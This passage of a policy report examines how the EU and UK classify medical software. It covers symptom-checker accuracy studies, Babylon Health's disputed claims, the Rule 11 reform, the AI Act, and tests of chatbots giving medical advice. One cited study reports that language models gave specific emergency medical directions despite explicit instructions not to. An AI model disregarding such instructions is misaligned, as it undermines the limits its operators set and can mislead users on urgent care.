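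Studies in which patients use the software themselves are harder to run. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022) reported that there was little evidence on how accurate checkers were when patients with urgent conditions used them directly. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) still described the safety data as limited and the earlier samples as small. Meer works for a software company.

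### Babylon Health

The London company Babylon Health offered a symptom checker alongside video appointments with doctors and ran a large general practice for the National Health Service (NHS). It said that the triage part of its service was registered with the MHRA as a class I device, which meant that no approved body had to examine its evidence.

On 27 June 2018, the company claimed at the Royal College of Physicians that its software could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors. In one test, the software scored 81% on sample questions from the exam for British general practitioners (GPs), which had an average pass mark of 72%. Press headlines included the South China Morning Post's *Artificial-intelligence cyberdoctor does better than human GPs on tests*.

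The claim was based on *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), by Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon. The software they describe contained a network of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, with probabilities drawn partly from epidemiological data and partly from doctors' estimates. It worked out the likely causes of a user's symptoms, then chose the advice with the lowest expected harm, with a penalty for sending people to more urgent care than they needed. Fixed rules determined the advice for certain dangerous combinations of symptoms.

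For the main test, independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients in mock consultations with the software and with seven other doctors. An outside judge then set a range of acceptable triage advice for each case. Advice within the range counted as appropriate, and advice at least as urgent as the bottom of the range counted as safe.

The last column of the table is a simple average of the published scores of six doctors. It leaves out the seventh doctor for reasons explained below.

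| | Babylon | Seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct condition was on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of the listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, reviewed the paper within days (Coiera 2018, *Paper Review*). He pointed out that all the vignettes were about conditions the software already covered, and that the GPs who played patients might have known how best to present information to Babylon. There were no statistical tests, so the differences might have been due to chance. Doctor B had diagnosed far worse than the other doctors and had seen 78 cases, while most of them saw about 50. Without Doctor B, the other doctors beat the software on every measure of diagnosis, though on one measure by only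 0.3 percentage points.

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Coiera compared the test to measuring a program on the data used to develop it, but Razzaki and colleagues say they kept the test vignettes separate from those used in development. The safe triage finding also holds when Doctor B is excluded, and when each of three Babylon GPs set the acceptable range instead. The result for appropriate triage depended more on who was judging. When one of those GPs judged, 74% of the software's advice was appropriate, compared with 83.5% of the doctors'.

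In the paper, the software got credit for an exam question if the correct condition was among its top three suggestions. It did this for 13 of 15 questions from one part of the exam and 27 of 36 from another, and the 81% score is roughly the average of those two percentages. If human candidates had to give a single answer, as Coiera assumed, the comparison with the pass mark was unfair.

According to one footnote in the paper, Babylon had not yet released the version it tested, so the results did not describe the product that patients were using in June 2018. According to another, the company was not suggesting that its chatbot provided a diagnosis. A maker had good reason to be careful about that word, since allowing direct diagnosis would have put the software in class IIa.

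In a November 2018 letter to The Lancet, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong saw no convincing evidence that Babylon's software could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and thought it "might perform significantly worse". One objection was that doctors, not lay users, had entered the data. Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018) covers both the letter and Babylon's reply. The company's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, answered that the study was a pilot, that the paper had called for larger studies with real patients, and that the company had not meant to claim superiority in natural settings. His reply describes the conclusion of Babylon's paper fairly, but the headlines had given the public a different impression.

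Hamish Fraser, the letter's first author, had earlier helped test several symptom checkers for the magazine Wired UK. Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. When Undark asked about clinical trials, Babylon said it had tested the technology in other ways and was enlisting university researchers to help start randomised studies.

### The regulator's dealings with Babylon

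The most persistent critic was David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist who posted videos of the chatbot's mistakes, at first under a pseudonym. In one comparison described by Undark, he entered sudden chest pain and nausea for a 59-year-old smoker. The software suggested depression or a panic attack if the smoker was a woman, but for a man it also raised the possibility of serious heart problems and recommended emergency care.

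In February 2020, Babylon called Watkins a "troll". It said that people had used its software millions of times and that no patient had reported harm, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (2020). The company also said that it had found only 20 "genuine errors" in his 2,400 tests. These figures don't give a useful error rate, because Watkins chose his cases to probe for faults and Babylon's own panel decided which results counted as errors. But the company corrected 20 faults that an outsider had found in software already on the market.

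The MHRA had begun looking into safety concerns about the chatbot in 2018, according to Lintern's *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021). It met Watkins in October 2020, and in December two of its senior officials wrote to him that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". The officials also told him that several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit. HSJ's *Regulator reveals 'concerns' over Babylon's 'chatbot'* (2021) made the letter public in March 2021. MedCity News (2021) explained that Britain had been expected to adopt the EU's stricter rules in 2020 but had left the EU, so makers of such chatbots still only had to register them, without needing approval.

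Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty. When someone asked for the agency's correspondence with doctors about the company, the MHRA replied that the law prohibited it from releasing information about a named manufacturer (*Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)*, 2021). The regulator may have done a good deal in private, but outsiders could not have distinguished a product it had examined and found acceptable from one it lacked the power to deal with.

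### Skin cancer apps

Users of skin cancer apps photograph a mole, and the app rates the risk that it is malignant. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) reviewed nine accuracy studies of six apps, covering a little over 700 moles and other skin lesions. Many of the studies were small and poorly designed, and the apps often could not evaluate the images.

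The journal corrected *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020) two weeks after publication. The reviewers had confused skinScan, a current CE-marked app, with SkinScan, an older app that was the predecessor of another product, SkinVision. The correction left skinScan with no published peer-reviewed studies. SkinVision had three, covering 267 lesions, of which 66 were malignant or premalignant. The study of its predecessor had included only 15 lesions. Ordinary buyers had little chance of checking a maker's claims if even specialist reviewers could mistake one product's evidence for another's.

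In 2022, a larger test of SkinVision, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, compared the app with dermatologists on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app recognised about as many melanomas as the dermatologists did, but it also flagged many harmless lesions. It scored between 62% and 72% at telling melanomas from harmless lesions, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect discrimination scores 100%. A 2026 review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, concludes that the evidence still does not support using such apps on their own to diagnose melanoma.

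### Published evidence behind radiology software

Radiology software analyses X-rays and other scans, usually for a specialist who also sees the image. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) searched for published studies of 100 CE-marked AI products from 54 companies and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them.

Hospitals choosing among the 64 products therefore often had only the maker's claims and, for some products, a certificate to rely on. The products may still have been accurate and tested, since a maker can satisfy the law with clinical data in a confidential technical file. The survey also does not isolate the effect of self-certification, because a CE mark may or may not involve a notified body.

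Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, updated the survey with 173 products and papers published up to March 2023. Like the original, the update sorts studies by what they measured, from technical performance and diagnostic accuracy at the lowest levels to effects on doctors' decisions, patients' health and costs at the higher ones. A program can read scans accurately without helping anyone, for instance if the radiologist would have seen the same thing.

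Third-party certification does not make the evidence public either. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined the transparency of 14 class IIb radiology products, all of which would have needed a notified body's certificate. One of them, a Siemens Healthineers program for prostate scans, had been on the market since May 2020 and had only one associated publication.

### Wrong advice and harm

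This evidence does not show how many people self-certified software has injured. The tests count wrong answers, and a wrong answer harms someone only if that person acts on it and would otherwise have done better. Users may ignore the advice or phone a doctor anyway. Babylon said that no patient had reported harm, but patients may not notice such errors.

The results also describe tools the public could find online, a broader category than devices whose makers had declared that they met the law. The 2015 sample mixed American and British symptom checkers, including some from the Mayo Clinic and the NHS, and one product in the later tests only listed advice for common complaints. Many of these tools were not registered as medical devices anywhere.

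Machal's *Impact of Class I Software as Medical Devices (SaMDs) on Public Health* examined ten symptom checkers that carried a CE mark in class I under the old EU directive. Only two of the makers gave an accuracy figure on their websites, both 93%. That is about twice the 2020 median for listing the correct diagnosis first, though the makers may have measured something different. Only one of the ten mentioned following the risk management standard for medical devices. The others may have followed it without saying so, but customers had no way of knowing.

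### Did upclassification make the software safer?

The case for upclassification assumes that self-certified software is often wrong, and that an outside assessor would reduce its errors or keep the worst products off the market. Researchers could test the second assumption by running the same cases through a product before and after it moved to a higher class, or by comparing self-certified products with third-party certified ones that do the same job. None of the studies and reviews described above does either.

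The main tests were done too early to allow the first comparison. Hill and colleagues collected their data in Australia between November 2018 and January 2019, two years before the new Australian rules took effect. Schmieding and colleagues tested their checkers in 2020, and the EU's Regulation did not apply until May 2021. These studies could serve as a baseline if someone repeated them on certified products.

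Several symptom checkers have since moved to a higher risk class, Babylon's among the first. Its instructions for use, *Symptom Checker ('Triage')* (Babylon Health, 2022), describe it as CE-marked in class IIb under the Regulation. They promise "safe and appropriate" triage information but give no accuracy figures. They also say that the checker is only for non-emergencies, and that people with symptoms of a heart attack, including severe chest pain, must not use it. This restriction may be sensible, but someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will not know that it applies to them. If researchers had tested the class IIb version only on its permitted uses, it might have scored better than the old one even if the software had not improved.

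Machal lists Ada, another symptom checker, among the class I products, and in the 2020 test it was one of the four that beat the median lay person at recognising emergencies. Ada Health has since obtained a class IIa certificate from the notified body TÜV SÜD, which audited the company and reviewed its technical documents and clinical studies. If Ada does well in a future test, that will not necessarily be because of the notified body's review, since the product was already among the better ones when its maker certified it. Simple comparisons between self-certified and externally certified products have the same problem. Companies with good evidence are more likely to apply for external certificates and to get them, so externally certified products could be more accurate even if the assessors never improved any of them.

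Infermedica may offer a better opportunity to compare software from before and after certification. Its checker was one of the two in Machal's list with a published accuracy of 93%, and Infermedica's *Not all AI is created equal* announces the company's class IIb certification. An independent group could test archived and current versions on the same unpublished cases, if the company still had the old version and agreed to share it. To separate the assessor's influence from ordinary software updates, the group would also need to know which changes the notified body had asked for. It would also have to count products that makers withdrew or never launched, since patients could be better off without a checker that misses half of all emergencies but worse off without a good one.

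## How did industry respond, and why are the rules being reopened?

Industry's main complaint about Rule 11 is that makers can certify almost no medical software themselves, however harmless it is. Trade associations and consultants were saying this before the Medical Device Regulation took effect. The complaint became more persuasive when the whole device system ran into delays, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the rule as part of a much broader revision.

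### The industry case

The Johner Institute argues, in an article last updated in 2023, that nearly any software for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease belongs in class IIa or higher because it also provides information for medical decisions. The institute found only a few exceptions, such as an app that recommends cardio workouts to prevent illness. It also expected some products to rise by more than one class.

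| Product | Class under the old directive | Class under Rule 11, according to the Johner Institute |
|---|---|---|
| App that helps choose cancer drugs and calculate the dose | I | III |
| Software that checks whether a patient's medication is safe | I | III, depending on the medicine |
| Software that suggests diagnoses from test results | I | IIb or III |
| App for diagnosing sleep apnoea | I | IIa or higher |

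The institute calls the dosing software in the first row "highly critical" and does not defend the old classes. But it objects that the EU has gone to the other extreme, so that even fairly harmless software might end up in class III.

A maker whose software leaves class I has to pay a notified body and usually needs a certified quality system. The institute says this multiplies costs and hurts app developers, start-ups and university spin-offs most, but it gives no amounts. It also argues that a product kept off the market cannot help anyone, so the people who wrote the rule should weigh the lives it saves against the lives lost because new devices are unavailable. The institute does not make that comparison itself. It sells advice to device makers, so it hears a lot about their costs, although complicated rules also bring it business.

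COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of companies that make imaging equipment and health IT. The association says that ambiguities in the current rule leave little room for software in class I and make the EU less attractive for new software. It also reports that in April 2026 the EU's device database, Eudamed, contained only three class III software items. All three were for programming implanted nerve stimulators and were classified that way because of the implant, not Rule 11.

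Almost five years after the Regulation took effect, the database listed no independent software in class III, the class the Johner Institute had expected for several existing products. The official guidance may have persuaded makers and notified bodies to settle on lower classes, or some makers may have stayed out of the EU. The EU was also still phasing in the database, and many older products had not yet had to change class.

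Some in the industry disagree with the complaint. Citeline's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* features a regulatory consultant who spent 300 hours writing a guide to the subject. About 500 people asked for the guide on LinkedIn in one month, which suggests that many companies were at least confused.

The critics arguably overstate the extra burden. The safety requirements already apply in class I, so moving to class IIa mainly adds an audit, the assessor's fee and a wait. The move would be much more expensive for a company that had neglected its class I duties, but Rule 11 did not cause that additional expense.

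### Notified bodies and delays

The complaint about waiting has better support. When the Regulation took effect in May 2021, very few notified bodies had been designated under it, and makers of existing devices also needed new certificates. The Commission blames the early bottleneck on this shortage, the stricter requirements and manufacturers who were not ready. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests, according to the proposal as circulated by the Council of the European Union. Lawrence Tallon of the MHRA, the UK regulator, said that the extra work had stretched the notified bodies and that products were taking "much, much longer" to reach the market, as reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

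In 2023, the EU extended the transition period to prevent shortages. Devices certified under the old directives can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. Software that its makers certified themselves before May 2021, but that now needs a notified body's approval, has until the end of 2028 if the makers applied in time and have not significantly changed its design or purpose. Some of the software that Rule 11 moved out of self-certification may therefore still be in use without outside approval.

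The Commission's evaluation of the Regulation found that it was making devices safer, but acknowledged that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the rules are meeting their safety objectives. It also found "high and often disproportionate compliance costs", and that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain.

The Commission's explanatory memorandum estimates that the proposal would save more than €3 billion a year. The European Parliament's summary of the file puts the savings at €3.3 billion, of which €2.4 billion is administrative. That is just under 2% of sales in the European medical technology market, which was worth about €170 billion in 2024. The estimate is the Commission's own and covers all medical devices and laboratory tests, so it does not measure how much Rule 11 costs software makers. The memorandum gives no figures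 for certification times, notified bodies' fees or the number of withdrawn products, and leaves the detailed evidence to accompanying staff papers.

The Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025 drew 427 valid submissions. Companies and business associations, which had a commercial interest in cheaper rules, sent 260 of them (61%). Notified bodies sent five and consumer organisations sent one. Respondents broadly supported simplification, as one would expect from a mostly commercial group, but they also wanted to keep safety standards high. Political pressure also came from the European Parliament, which had called for an urgent revision in October 2024, and from nine member states, including France and Germany, which had set out their own list of reforms a month later.

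The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It argued that the simplification measures had "no viable alternatives" and that an assessment would be inappropriate for reasons of timing and efficiency. The EU may now replace Rule 11 without fully comparing the options. Legislators cited no evidence about software when they added the rule in 2016.

### What the Commission proposed

On 16 December 2025, the Commission adopted its proposal, COM(2025) 1023. The new Rule 11 is a small part of it. According to the text from the Council of the European Union, other changes would reduce what notified bodies do for products that stay in the middle classes.

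| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid for at most five years | No expiry date, unless the notified body has a reason to set one; periodic reviews instead |
| Technical files for class IIa and non-implantable class IIb devices | The notified body examines a sample before certification and more files afterwards | One representative device per category or group; more only if monitoring data raise concerns |
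| Surveillance audits | At least once a year | Every two years if there are no safety issues; audits may be remote |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for cause |

Moving a product from class I to class IIa would therefore add less scrutiny than it does now. The changes also rely less on routine checks and more on checks prompted by signs of trouble, which a symptom checker's wrong advice may never produce. One of the Commission's indicators of success is that serious incidents do not increase, but for such software the number could stay low because nobody reports the errors.

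Other parts of the proposal would tighten control. Teams that include experts from the Commission and other member states would check on notified bodies at least every two years. Member states would have to give their national authorities enough staff and money. Makers of connected devices would have to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting.

The proposal is also meant to make assessment cheaper and more predictable. The Commission could set the level of notified bodies' fees, and the bodies would have to charge small firms less. A maker and its notified body could agree in advance on a change plan that lets the maker release specified updates without seeking approval each time. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, notes that makers have used similar plans in the United States, mostly for software. Such plans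 would suit AI products that change often, as long as they cover what a change could break.

### The new Rule 11

Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, explained the new rule at a conference that Al-Faruque covered. She said the Commission wanted to match a program's class to its clinical risk, avoid raising the class of software that has little effect on patients, and follow the categories of the IMDRF, the international forum of medical device regulators. She admitted that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

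The proposed rule, which COCIR reproduces, covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and has a medical use such as diagnosis, treatment or prevention. Such software is in class I unless one of three exceptions applies:

- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation, with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation, with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
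- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

COCIR argues that no product could fall into class I under the new rule, even though the rule appears to make that class the default. Any disease puts the patient in a critical, serious or non-serious situation, and the exception for class IIa covers all non-serious situations. Where several parts of a rule apply, the strictest one determines the class. On this reading, even an app for seasonal allergies would need assessment by a notified body.

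The forum's grid suggests another reading. Its first column covers software that treats or diagnoses, and the EU's version puts such software in class III for critical conditions, IIb for serious ones and IIa for non-serious ones. The opening words of the three exceptions follow the same order. The drafters may have had that column in mind and left out the words "treats or diagnoses". If so, software that only drives or informs the management of a non-serious condition would stay in class I.

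The Commission's stated purpose supports the reading based on the grid, since its summary of the proposal lists software among the products that would move to lower classes. But the proposal's wording supports COCIR's reading. Legislators could settle the matter by adding the missing words.

### The chest-pain app again

The reform would change very little for the app that tells people with chest pain to wait or go to hospital. The app would be in class IIb on the grid reading and class III on the literal reading, the same two results as under the current guidance and the current rule. Even if the maker could pass the advice off as merely informing the user, the app would be in class IIa and would still need a notified body.

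A more general symptom checker could be affected if its maker says it is only for minor complaints. The table compares the two readings of the Commission's text with COCIR's main proposal, which classifies software partly by whether a health professional oversees its output.

| Product | Commission's text, literal reading | Commission's text, grid reading | COCIR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| App gives chest-pain advice directly to the user | III | IIb | III |
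| The same app also diagnoses a heart attack, for the user to act on at once | III | III | III |
| A doctor must approve the chest-pain advice first | III | IIa or IIb | IIa |
| Symptom checker gives triage advice for minor complaints only | IIa | I | I |

The last row shows where self-certification could return. The instructions for Babylon's class IIb symptom checker told people with heart attack symptoms not to use it. Under the grid reading, another maker could write a similar restriction, argue that its product is only for non-serious conditions, and certify the product itself. But people often use a symptom checker because they do not know whether their condition is serious. A notified body might ask how the software deals with such users, but a class I maker would not need a notified body's approval.

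COCIR also worries that makers will choose convenient words to describe their software, but it focuses on the wrong words. It says that whether software stays in class I would depend on whether it "informs" or "drives" clinical management. Under the proposed text, both kinds of software are in class IIa or higher if the condition is serious or critical, and the text does not distinguish between them if the condition is non-serious. The word "inform" could therefore move a product from class IIb to IIa, but not to class I. A maker would gain more by describing the condition as non-serious.

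An assessor can observe whether software meets COCIR's alternative test, which is whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. If so, a mistake is less likely to reach the patient. However, COCIR also counts a professional who does not approve individual outputs but monitors the software over time, for example with a dashboard that shows whether its performance is getting worse. On that definition, a chest-pain app might drop from class III to class IIa because a doctor reviews its statistics, even though no doctor sees its advice to stay at home before the user follows it. COCIR insists that oversight must be real and not merely retrospective. That may exclude this case, but it is hard to reconcile with counting professionals who only monitor performance over time.

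The association has an interest in this criterion, as its members make imaging and radiotherapy equipment, which professionals operate. Even so, neither its main text nor its fallback version would let the developer of the chest-pain app certify it. The fallback would abolish class III for independent software and put the app in class IIb, or IIa with oversight. One of the association's arguments for the fallback is that class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, whereas a large study of existing scans may be better evidence for diagnostic software than a new trial. This is a good reason to ask for different evidence, but the rules could do that without lowering the class.

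Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects more broadly, warning in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) that the design of Rule 11 still risks systematic upclassification. MedTech Europe (2026) says the proposal rightly tackles many structural problems, but that in several areas its text does not yet deliver what the Commission promised.

### The link to the AI Act

The risk class of medical software that uses AI also affects its status under the EU's AI Act. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if the device needs third-party assessment. The Act then sets requirements for areas such as data governance, logging, robustness and human oversight, and the notified body is supposed to check these along with the medical requirements. AI software in class I does not become high-risk by this route. Moving a program from class IIa to class I can therefore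 remove the outside checks under both the medical rules and the AI Act, even if the program and its users stay the same.

Software can also be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists uses that count as high-risk in their own right, including emergency patient triage. Bitkom wants the EU to make sure this list does not cover medical devices after the reform. But for most uses on the list, including triage, the Act lets the developer carry out the conformity assessment alone. A class I triage app might therefore be officially high-risk and still be self-certified under both laws.

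The Commission's proposal would move the device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which the Commission says is needed to avoid overlapping requirements. Most of the Act would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, including those in class III. The Commission could add AI requirements to the device rules instead, but the proposal does not oblige it to. If it did add them, it would have to take the Act's requirements into account.

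Al-Faruque reports that Sebastian Fischer of the notified body TÜV SÜD said the change would effectively move the Act's requirements into the device regulations. That will happen only if the Commission uses its new powers. Until then, a notified body would still examine an AI device in class IIa or above, but under the general requirements for medical devices. The body would also have to meet some of the AI Act's standards for assessors.

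Some device makers want to keep the AI requirements. In the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a separate package of amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament decided to keep the high-risk requirements for medical devices and have notified bodies check compliance during the ordinary device assessment. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* welcomed this and said there had been a real risk of losing the AI-specific obligations in the name of simplification. But Bitkom supports the move to Section B.

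The Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in medical devices. The Commission expects the EU to adopt the device reform in the second quarter of 2027. If the EU keeps to that timetable and the move to Section B survives, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to medical devices.

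### The proposal in Parliament

According to EU Reporter's *‘Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety’*, Olivér Várhelyi, the health commissioner, promised "no compromise on safety" when he defended the proposal before Parliament's public health committee. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the plan. In *Proposal for a Regulation*, it also asked for predictable certification and for notified bodies to apply the rules consistently, so that small firms would know what to expect.

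The health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced that Parliament would vote in December. The Council had said Parliament's position would come in early 2027, so the December vote may be the committee's, with a vote by the full Parliament to follow.

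Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. The original Rule 11 entered the Regulation at that stage in 2016, so the software rule may still change after the committee's version. If the new rule leaves some software in class I in practice and takes effect before the end of 2028, the maker of a product still covered by the extended transition period could go from self-certification under the old directive to self-certification under the revised Regulation without ever getting a notified body's certificate.

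### The British draft

Britain is moving towards the EU's current rules just as the EU considers relaxing them. On 8 May 2026, the MHRA published draft new requirements that devices would have to meet before sale, according to Pharmacy Business' *MHRA invites views on proposed changes to medical device regulation*. The MHRA lists classification and software among the areas the new regulations would cover. Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* describes the draft as closely aligned with the existing EU framework.

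Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* explains that the draft would also open a new route to the British market for devices approved in the United States, Canada or Australia. British approved bodies would have fewer products to assess from scratch. The route would presumably not help the chest-pain app, since the American regulator does not generally enforce its device rules for symptom checkers, so the app would have no American approval for Britain to recognise.

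The classification of software caused an outcry. Experts quoted in HSJ's *Revealed* called the proposed amendments "a disgrace" and warned that the UK might be the easiest developed country for makers of high-risk AI devices to enter. In its summary of HSJ's report, the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) gives the example of a company that could release an AI chatbot for treating people with severe mental health problems and certify its safety itself, in the same category as a walking stick. ORCHA, a company that reviews health apps, names Hugh Harvey of Hardian Health and Ana Burman of Flok Health among the critics.

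The EU's wording suggests how such a gap could arise. The current Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that conducts therapy arguably does not inform a decision about treatment, because the conversation is itself the treatment. If so, it counts as "all other software", which is in class I. EU guidance largely avoids this result by applying the rule to all software with a medical purpose. A separate EU rule also puts therapeutic software in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's care. A country that copied the wording of Rule 11 without the guidance or the separate rule would be left with the gap.

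If the critics quoted in HSJ have read the draft correctly, it also departs from the government's own 2022 plan to adopt the international forum's categories. Under that plan, software that treats a serious condition would be in class IIb and software that treats a critical condition would be in class III, so an approved body would have to examine the chatbot in either case.

The MHRA ran a survey on the draft until 19 June 2026, according to Trotter and Read's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. Tallon has defended the agency's general approach as proportionate to risk, though he was not responding to HSJ's report. RAPS reports that he gave the example of class B laboratory tests, the second-lowest of four classes. He said the MHRA had decided to let their makers certify them, partly to avoid a backlog like the EU's. The number of available assessors can therefore influence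 which products get an outside check, even though it has no bearing on how dangerous they are.

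## What happens when a general-purpose chatbot gives medical advice?

In Britain, a company that sells a therapy chatbot must at least register it as a medical device, even if the company certifies it itself. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not have to register it, although users can ask it for the same help. Patients often turn to public AI tools for mental health support, according to PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), even though those tools typically have another purpose and lack clinical validation.

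Under both British and EU law, the maker's stated purpose determines whether a product is a medical device. Regulators look for a medical purpose in the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material. If the maker claims none there, heavy medical use by the public does not by itself make the product a medical device.

### The same advice from two products

Suppose a start-up builds the chest-pain app from the earlier sections on a commercial language model. The model's developer also offers the model to the public as a general-purpose chatbot, with a warning not to rely on it for medical advice. One user tells the app about a tight chest, and another tells the chatbot about the same symptom. Both products reply that the pain is probably muscular and can wait until Monday.

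| Step under EU law | Chest-pain app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What does the maker say the product is for? | Deciding whether to seek care, which is a medical purpose | Any task, with no medical claim |
| Which risk class is it in? | IIb or III | None, because it is not a device |
| What must the maker do before sale? | Carry out a clinical evaluation and satisfy a notified body | Nothing under device law |
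| What must the maker do after sale? | Monitor the product and report serious incidents | Nothing under device law |

The chatbot's developer does not even self-certify, so there is no technical file for an authority to demand later.

The start-up also becomes responsible for a model it did not build. If the developer updates the model and the app's advice changes, the start-up has to notice and deal with the change. The developer can make the same update to its own chatbot without telling a medical regulator.

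In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can ask health questions and connect their medical records and wellness apps. In its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the new product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The product was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

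### What tests of chatbots have found

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would keep to the American criteria for decision support software that does not count as a medical device. The researchers gave the models the criteria, instructed them to comply, and asked for advice on preventive care and emergencies. The models generally complied on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave specific directions of the kind the FDA would expect from a device. The FDA treats urgent advice as a device function partly because the user has no time to check the reasoning behind it.

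The study did not measure the quality of the advice, some of which was appropriate for a bystander, such as to call an ambulance. It bears instead on the maker's statement of purpose. A maker of ordinary software that disclaims diagnosis can leave out the code that diagnoses, but a language model can still diagnose after its developer has disclaimed that use, and even after an explicit instruction not to.

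In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. They asked what condition might be responsible and what the patient should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever source they normally would.

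| | Models given the full scenario | Participants using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Users left out important details, the models did not always ask for them, and users did not always pick the right suggestion from those offered. A developer that tested only its model would have reported the model-only results in the first column, and an outside assessor who did the same might have too.

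The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain may describe it more carefully or panic. The comparison with the control group gives no reason to think that people would have chosen the right level of care more often without the chatbots, so the study is stronger evidence for doubting their benefits than for banning them.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health product soon after its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes across 21 areas of medicine and presented each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergency cases. It told some patients with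 diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, the advice was far more likely to change when a relative played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

It therefore recognised about the same proportion of emergencies as the median symptom checker of 2020, although the two sets of cases differ too much to rank one against the other. The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so the test did not include the communication problems that Bean and colleagues found. It also included many repeated versions of the same cases, so it is less informative than a test on 960 different patients would be. OpenAI told the Guardian that the study did not reflect how people typically used the product, and that the company was continually updating the model.

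The models in the studies by Weissman, Bean and their colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT Health without changing the product's name, so a result from early 2026 does not describe the product a user opens in December. Better medical knowledge may help less than expected, because the older models already named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases when they had all the facts. A newer model that asked better questions could narrow the gap, but only a test with real users would show whether it does.

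### The British workshop on intended purpose

In Britain, regulators and developers have discussed the problem through the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing ways to regulate medical AI. (It is separate from the similarly named temporary risk class that the agency proposed in 2021.) The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 discussion of language models among people from industry, the NHS, universities, regulators and patient groups. It records the delegates' opinions, not MHRA policy.

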